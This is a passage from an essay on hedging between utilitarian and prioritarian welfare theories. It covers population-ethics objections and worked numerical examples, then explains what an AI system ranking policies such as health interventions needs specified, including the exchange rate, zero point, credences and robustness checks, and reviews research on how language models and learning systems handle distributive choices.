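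B is better than A, because Pia and Quinn exist in both outcomes and the square roots of their levels sum to 12 in B and 11 in A. C is as good as B, because Pia's level is the same in both and Rosa replaces Quinn at an equal level. So C should be better than A. But only Pia exists in both A and C. Her loss in C counts for 16 × (8 − 6) = 32, while having Rosa at 36 instead of Quinn at 9 counts for only 27, so A is better than C. Holtug concludes that prioritarianism should apply to everyone.

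### The repugnant conclusion

Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" is the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Both of our theories imply this if neutral lives add no value. Suppose that lives at 64 are very good and lives at 1 are barely worth living. Under utilitarianism, a population of more than 640 billion people at 1 is better than one of ten billion at 64. Under prioritarianism with the square root, more than 80 billion people at 1 are enough.

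A population of 100 billion at level 1 would have less than a sixth of the smaller population's total well-being, so the prioritarian ranking looks even worse than the utilitarian one. Holtug calls this the super-repugnant conclusion. The corrected Kolm-Pollak function requires about 421 billion people at level 1, but no new life can be worth more than 1 on that function, so about 700 billion people at level 1 are better than ten billion people at any level.

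The exchange rate doesn't affect what either theory implies on its own, and it affects the hedge only modestly. For an agent with equal credence in the two theories, about 113 billion people at level 1 are enough if k is 16, and about 142 billion if k is 8. Matching whole lives moves the hedge closer to utilitarianism but doesn't avoid the conclusion.

A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion, because adding lives below that level makes the outcome worse. Adler and Treich favour a critical level above the life just worth living for this reason. An agent who hedges between utilitarianism and prioritarianism needs only one of the theories to have a positive critical level. If utilitarianism has a critical level of 0 and prioritarianism has one of 16, with k at 16, an evenly divided agent counts new lives below about 11 as losses. Even an agent with 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism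 counts new lives below about 0.5 as losses.

But critical levels have a repugnant implication of their own. *Utilitarianism on the front lines* (2022) credits Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber with the point that these theories lead to the repugnant conclusion if the critical level is zero and to the "very sadistic conclusion" if it is positive. The very sadistic conclusion is that enough lives worth living can be worse than a population of terrible ones. With a critical level of 16, utilitarianism ranks eight people at level 1, who score a total of −120, below one person at −100, who scores −116. The Kolm-Pollak function gives more weight to the terrible life, so it takes 18 people at level 1 to produce the same ranking.

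The original problem also returns for lives just above the critical level. With c at 16, a population of more than 480 billion people at 17 is better than one of ten billion at 64 under utilitarianism, and about 325 billion are enough with the square root. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) suggests that this may not seem very repugnant if the critical level is high enough. But raising the level makes the sadistic problem worse, because adding even fairly good lives then counts as a loss.

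Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, presses a further objection, which targets prioritarians in particular. It seems wrong to prefer less total well-being, spread over more people, when everyone in the smaller population would be better off. Yet one person at 100 scores 10 on the square root, while that person at 50 and a second person at 49 score 14.07. Francis argues that prioritarians can't escape by refusing to add up scores across populations of different sizes:

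1. Start with one person at 100 and add another at level 1. This does not make things worse, because the new life is worth living.
2. Move to 50 and 49. Prioritarians must call this an improvement, because it is a slightly leaky transfer to someone much worse off.
3. If "better than" is transitive, one person at 100 cannot be at least as good as two people at 50 and 49.

A prioritarian with a critical level can reject the first step, since a life at level 1 is below the critical level. Francis replies that the argument works equally well at higher welfare levels, where even this prioritarian accepts that adding a life is no loss. With a critical level of 16, the square-root function still ranks two people at 500 above one person at 1,001.

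Parfit answered that prioritarianism does not apply when different people would exist, and that those cases need other principles. He compared the difficulty to the problems that infinite quantities of happiness cause for theories that work well with finite ones. Francis objects that this defence would succeed only if every theory had the same difficulty, and total utilitarianism does not have it.

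Although this objection counts against prioritarianism, other cases support the view. Holtug points out that prioritarians give more weight to preventing a life at −48 than to creating one at 48. The corrected Kolm-Pollak function gives prevention about twice the weight, while utilitarianism weights the two equally. Someone who finds this asymmetry plausible has some reason to raise their credence in prioritarianism, and someone who can't accept welfare diffusion has a reason to lower it. Adjusting k is no substitute for changing that credence, because every hedge that gives prioritarianism some weight is itself prioritarian, so Francis's argument applies to it too.

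## What an AI system must have specified before it can hedge

A person who hedges between utilitarianism and prioritarianism can leave the exchange rate vague until a hard case comes up, but an AI system that scores every option uses some exchange rate from the start, even if nobody chose it. Its designers can avoid setting one by accident if they write down each decision before the system runs.

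### A specification for two health policies

Layard and Oparina compare two policies that cost the same. Policy A raises 1,000 people from 2 to 3 on the 0–10 life-satisfaction scale, and policy B raises 1,500 people from 8 to 9. B is better by 500 points on an unweighted total. With the median weights from their survey, A is better, scoring 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 against B's 1,500 × 50 = 75,000.

Suppose a health funder wants a system to rank policies like these while hedging evenly between utilitarianism and prioritarianism. The system's specification might look like this.

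| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Welfare measure | Average life satisfaction over a whole life; each point is an equal benefit for everyone |
| Zero | The neutral life, placed at a rating of 1 |
| Priority function | g(w) = √w, with w in points above the zero |
| Exchange rate | The theories agree about a small benefit to someone rated 7, so w* = 6 points and k = 2√6, or about 4.90 point^(1/2) |
| Credences | 0.5 in each theory; new arguments multiply the odds |
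| Value of an added life | Not set; the funder's ethics committee decides any case that affects births or lifespans |
| Fragile verdicts | Recalculate with the zero at 0 and 2, and with reference ratings from 3 to 9; if the ranking changes, tell the committee which entry changed it |

The reference rating of 7 was the most common answer in Layard and Oparina's sample. With these entries, policy A raises people from 1 to 2 points above the zero, and policy B raises people from 7 to 8 points above it. The gains in √w add up to 414 for A and 274 for B. Multiplying the difference of 140 by k gives 687, more than B's utilitarian margin of 500, so the system ranks A first.

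The recalculation shows how much this depends on the zero. The reference rating stays at 7 throughout the table.

| Rating of the neutral life | k | Prioritarian margin × k | Credence in prioritarianism needed to choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.29 | 320 | 61% |
| 1 | 4.90 | 687 | 42% |
| 2 | 4.47 | 3,156 | 14% |

A system divided evenly between the utilitarian and prioritarian views chooses B if the neutral life is at 0 and A if it is at 1 or 2. If the neutral life is above 2, the people whom policy A would help start below zero, where the square root is undefined, and the system has to stop. Lowering the reference rating to 3 while keeping the zero at 1 also changes the choice to B. Because the choice is so sensitive to these settings, the system should refer it to the committee.

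These specifications also constrain one another. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists, for each kind of welfare information, the welfare functions that satisfy a standard set of conditions. Under those conditions, a system that can compare people's gains in welfare but not their levels can only add up utilities, not their square roots.

### What human choices reveal

Designers might prefer to learn these entries from people's choices, but no amount of data from people who are certain of one theory would reveal k, because they never have to weigh one theory against the other. The choices of someone certain of utilitarianism reveal only a utilitarian ranking, and those of someone certain of prioritarianism reveal only the shape of g.

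A person who hedges does weigh them, but their choices depend only on k multiplied by the odds on prioritarianism. If we call this product r, the person ranks outcomes as if each life had a value of

w + r·g(w), where r = (1 − p)k/p

We can estimate someone's r from the running example by asking for the smallest gain to the person at 16 that they would choose over 8 units for the person at 64. A utilitarian answers 8, and a prioritarian who uses the square root answers 4.12. Someone who answers 5.53 has an r of about 16.

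That person might have p = 0.5 and k = 16, or p = 0.2 and k = 4. We can't tell which from their choices, even if we watch how they respond to new arguments.

The difference matters when a designer edits the credences directly. Suppose a system has learned to imitate this person, and the designer sets its credence in prioritarianism to 70 per cent. If k is 16, r becomes 37.3 and the system helps the person at 16. If k is 4, r becomes 9.3, just below the threshold of 9.75, and the system helps the person at 64. The designer could work out k from r by asking people for their credences, provided that people can report them accurately.

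Other data have the same limitation. If people choose more consistently when more is at stake, how often they choose each option shows how large each margin is relative to the noise in their decisions. But the unknown noise level multiplies both p and (1 − p)k, so only their ratio can be recovered. According to *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025), brain measurements can separate decision models that predict identical choices. But neither choices nor brain measurements identify the welfare criterion.

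An agent's choices do not even show that it is hedging. An answer of 5.53 also fits a pure prioritarian with an Atkinson γ of about 0.29. Questions about other welfare levels can distinguish the two, because only the hedging agent acts more like a utilitarian as people become better off. But no question can distinguish the hedging agent from a pure prioritarian whose priority function is w + 16√w.

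### Learning a welfare function

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, studied how a system could infer a policymaker's welfare function from past decisions. They assumed that the function is a power mean,

M = (a₁u₁^q + … + a_d u_d^q)^(1/q)

where the u's are the utilities of d people and the a's are weights that add up to 1. With equal weights and q below 1, this ranks outcomes in the same way as an Atkinson function with γ = 1 − q. Setting q to 1 gives utilitarianism.

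The number of pairwise comparisons needed to learn the function grows with log d if the weights are known and with d log d if they are unknown. Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method on utilities estimated for 18 people involved in a US food-donation service, such as donors, volunteers and dispatchers. The options were hundreds of organisations that might receive a donation.

The welfare judgements in this test were simulated. Pardeshi and colleagues set q to 2.72 in one experiment and −1.62 in another, added noise, and checked whether the algorithm could recover the values. Its estimates were more accurate with more data and less noise. A q of 2.72 gives priority to the better off, so these numbers are not evidence of anyone's moral views.

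The method also assumes positive utilities, so it needs a zero that nobody falls below, and multiplicative invariance, which excludes agents that hedge. Small trade-offs by a person who hedges with an r of 16 would suggest a q of about 0.58 at levels 1 and 4, 0.71 at levels 16 and 64, and 0.87 at levels 256 and 1,024. A learner that reports a single q would therefore mispredict some of this person's choices.

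Past decisions may also be poor moral evidence. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) describes research that infers welfare weights from government policy. In one study, the implied weights were higher for people with high incomes. A system that imitated those policies would learn to favour the better off.

Surveys ask about moral weight more directly, but the results depend heavily on the method. Layard and Oparina's estimate of γ is 0.61 among respondents who said the questions made complete sense, but −0.10 among the 21 per cent who said they made no sense at all. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) used gambles instead and found that 87 per cent of participants were averse to inequality in society, and 73 per cent were more averse to it than to risk in their own lives.

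Layard and Oparina compare the results by setting the value of a rise from 2 to 4 at 100. A rise from 8 to 10 is then worth more than 50 in their survey, but only between about 2 and 13 in the gamble study. With the zero at the bottom of the scale, the gamble study's figures imply a γ of roughly 1.8 to 3.3. If the health funder replaced the square root with −1/w (γ = 2) and kept the other entries, the system would choose policy A even with 3 per cent credence in prioritarianism. For this decision, how researchers measured γ matters more than whether the funder's credence is 40 or 60 per cent.

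Many AI systems learn from people's comparisons of two responses. To apply utilitarianism or prioritarianism, a system needs a measure of how strongly people prefer one response to the other. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a single comparison can't distinguish an indifferent population from one divided between strong opposing preferences. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can in principle provide the missing information under certain assumptions, but someone still has to choose the welfare function.

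### Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents in simple grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit between 1 and 10 people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian reward is minus the number of people harmed. The deontological reward counts only harm that the agent causes, so it is −1 for diverting the trolley and 0 for doing nothing. The designer sets the agent's credence in each theory.

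Ecoffet and Lehman showed that averaging the two rewards makes the result depend on an arbitrary unit. They compared the original deontological theory with a "boosted" version that ranks the options identically but scores diverting the trolley at −10. At equal credence, an agent that averages the original rewards diverts the trolley if it would hit more than 2 people. With the boosted version, the trolley would have to hit more than 11, so the agent never diverts it.

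They therefore tried methods that need no exchange rate. One, which they call variance voting, is a form of the equal-variance method. Its result is the same for both versions of the deontological theory, but it can change when the agent also has a "doomsday" option that both theories rank last. In another method, the theories spend voting budgets to influence the agent's actions. Adding the doomsday option doesn't change this method's result, but the more probable theory can determine what the agent does however little it has at stake, and the agent may ignore an obvious compromise.

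Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest asking people what an agent should do under moral uncertainty and inferring a common scale from their answers. For utilitarianism and prioritarianism, this would give r. It would give k only if the researchers told people which credences to assume and people used them.

Later work has mostly changed other parts of the problem. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets designers rank moral theories in order of importance, with ties allowed, instead of setting an exchange rate. If they rank prioritarianism strictly above utilitarianism, the system in the running example chooses the person at 16, however large the utilitarian margin is. *MoralReason* (2025) uses 680 ambiguous scenarios to train language models to apply utilitarian, deontological or virtue ethics on request. A model trained this way could learn what each theory recommends without learning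 how to weigh the theories against each other.

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, treat credences as the shares of a population that support each theory, then adjust them for each action. In their example, a firefighting robot can save a patient or a supply of insulin that may save many people later. Szabo and Modgil multiply the robot's credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when it evaluates saving the insulin, because the robot can't reliably predict how long a blockade will continue.

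Under this method, an agent can choose an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose the first of two options is worth 10 under utilitarianism and 2 under prioritarianism, and the second is worth 9 and 1 on the same scale. If the credence in utilitarianism is 0.1 for the first option and 0.9 for the second, the first scores 2.8 and the second 8.2. Szabo and Modgil regard such results as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. This seems a good reason, when hedging between our two theories, to put uncertainty about consequences into the predicted welfare levels and keep the credences the same for every option. Szabo and Modgil leave open how to assign values to the options, so their method still needs a k.

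### Distributive choices by language models

A designer could skip the formula and ask a language model to allocate the benefit. Several research teams have tested how models do this, but the tests were not designed to distinguish utilitarians from prioritarians.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide goods among people who valued them differently, querying each model 100 times per problem. A person's utility was the sum of the values of the goods they received, so receiving nothing had a utility of zero. The models rarely minimised inequality when they had to come up with an allocation themselves, although people often do, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently preferred the most equal option when given a menu.

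A preference for equality is not evidence of prioritarianism. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's examples, two people can receive 35 each, 45 and 65, or 80 and 40. Every prioritarian rejects the equal allocation because both people do better with 45 and 65. The square-root function ranks 80 and 40 highest, and that allocation also has the highest total. An Atkinson function ranks 45 and 65 highest only if γ is above a threshold slightly greater than 2.

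In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign tasks to 12 smaller models. They counted each assigned task as welfare for its recipient and measured efficiency by successful answers per unit of cost. Most of the 20 models favoured efficiency and produced severe inequality, which Shi and colleagues call a utilitarian orientation. But the total number of tasks after any given round is the same however a model distributes them, so a utilitarian who cared only about the recipients' welfare, as this test defines it, would be indifferent between the distributions.

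The overall score is efficiency multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. This builds in an exchange rate, because a 10 per cent rise in the equality term (one minus the Gini coefficient) makes up for a 9 per cent fall in efficiency. On this score, assigning tasks at random did better than 15 of the 20 models. Threats and temptations in the prompt made the models' allocations more equal, so an allocation may reflect the wording of a request as much as any stable moral view.

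In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models with 150 people who had judged whether their own share of a pirate treasure was acceptable or they wanted to swap it. Each model answered the same sequences of ten questions, and its answers matched the participants' between 55 and 67 per cent of the time. Larger models were not reliably closer. Training two models on the human answers mostly taught them to give the most common response. Each share was valued by adding up dollar amounts, and nobody knew how well the pirates' lives had gone, so these judgements can't calibrate a priority function for lifetime welfare.

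Medical cases are more like the health funder's problem. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), every model chose justice more often than the other three principles of medical ethics tested. The models usually treated justice as equal distribution and less often as meeting need, which is closer to priority for the worse off. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) analyses a passage about whether to fund a paediatric wing or a screening clinic that would save 40 more lives a year. The passage recommends a pluralistic framework that weighs benefits against dignity and equity, but it gives no weights, so the framework doesn't settle which to fund.

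### Checks for hidden choices

Designers can test a system by changing its inputs and seeing whether its ranking changes.

| Change | Correct result | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Restate well-being in another unit | Same ranking | A constant without a unit |
| Place the neutral life elsewhere | A report of where the ranking changes | A zero fixed somewhere in the code |
| Add an option that is worse for everyone | Same ranking of the other options | A zero or k calculated from the menu |
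| Change the levels of people whom no option affects | Same ranking | A cap, average or inequality index in the score |
| Vary the reference level | A report of where the ranking changes | A default value of k that nobody chose |
| Replace p = 0.5 and k = 16 with p = 0.2 and k = 4 | Same ranking | A formula that does not combine p and k correctly |

Restating the health example on a 0–100 scale raises the utilitarian margin to 5,000 and the prioritarian margin to 443. The exchange rate then has to rise from 4.90 to 15.5 to keep A in first place, and if a programmer leaves it at 4.90, the system chooses B. With only one utility function, rescaling doesn't change the order of outcomes, so it is harmless that *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) divides utility by an endowment of 10 tokens. In a hedge, dividing only the utilitarian score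 by 10 would have the same effect as multiplying k by 10.

A zero in the code can reverse the priority given to the worse off. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives agents a reward that is meant to reduce inequality. The formula takes a power mean of gains and another of losses, then subtracts the second from the first. With an exponent of 0.5 and equal weights, gains of 2 and 2 score 2, while gains of 4 and 0 score only 1, so the equal split scores higher. But losses of 2 and 2 score −2, while losses of 4 and 0 score −1, so below zero the score is higher when one agent bears the whole loss.

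Changing the welfare levels of unaffected people can show that a rule resembling a hedge is not one. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) proposes a welfare function for medical triage that gives more priority to the worst off when overall welfare is low. Unlike in a hedge, the degree of priority depends on everyone's welfare, so a change in the welfare of unaffected people can alter the function's ranking of two patients.

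Designers can apply similar checks to a language model that has no written formula. They can ask the model for its switching point in the running choice, calculate r from the answer, and repeat the question with different wording, units and menus. If r is above 9.75 in some versions and below it in others, the model has no stable view about whom to help.

### Who should set the weights

Designers could leave the weights to people and have the system prepare the options. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) develops algorithms that find a small set of policies containing a nearly optimal one for every power mean from utilitarianism to absolute priority for the worst off. Decision-makers then choose from the set. This is useful when there are thousands of possible policies, but it doesn't help them choose between A and B. The guarantee of a nearly optimal policy also doesn't automatically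 cover hedges, which are not power means.

Even if a committee never discusses exchange rates, its choice between A and B implies a limit on r. With the square root and a zero at 1, choosing A is consistent with hedging only if r is above 3.57. Suppose the committee later prefers raising 1,200 people from 6 to 7 to raising 1,000 people from 3 to 4. That requires an r below 3.24. Unless the committee's credences have changed, no single value of r supports both decisions, and people in similar positions have been treated differently. A system that recorded the implied limits on r could point out the conflict before the second decision.

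Another proposal, from a comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, is to give each theory a share of the resources now and leave most of the bargaining until people understand the problem better. The health funder could spend half its budget on each policy. Because funding half of a policy produces half of its benefits, splitting the budget never gets a higher hedged score than funding the better-scoring policy alone. The reason to split would have to be fairness between the theories or the value of keeping options open. Splitting is also impossible when there is only one benefit to give, as in the running choice.

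Explicit weights make the system's reasons easier to examine. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that a system trained on human feedback can offer no real justification beyond having maximised its reward. With a written specification, someone who loses out can see that the result depended on placing the neutral life at 1 and challenge that entry. But officials may treat 4.90 as a discovery when it came from a judgement about people rated 7.

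The best arrangement for the health funder is probably to have an accountable body set the entries, much as NICE sets its severity weights, and to let the system apply them when the ranking passes the checks. If the ranking fails, the system would send the case back to that body with its calculations. The specification also has to cover what happens while the body deliberates, because on both theories funding neither policy is worse than funding either one.
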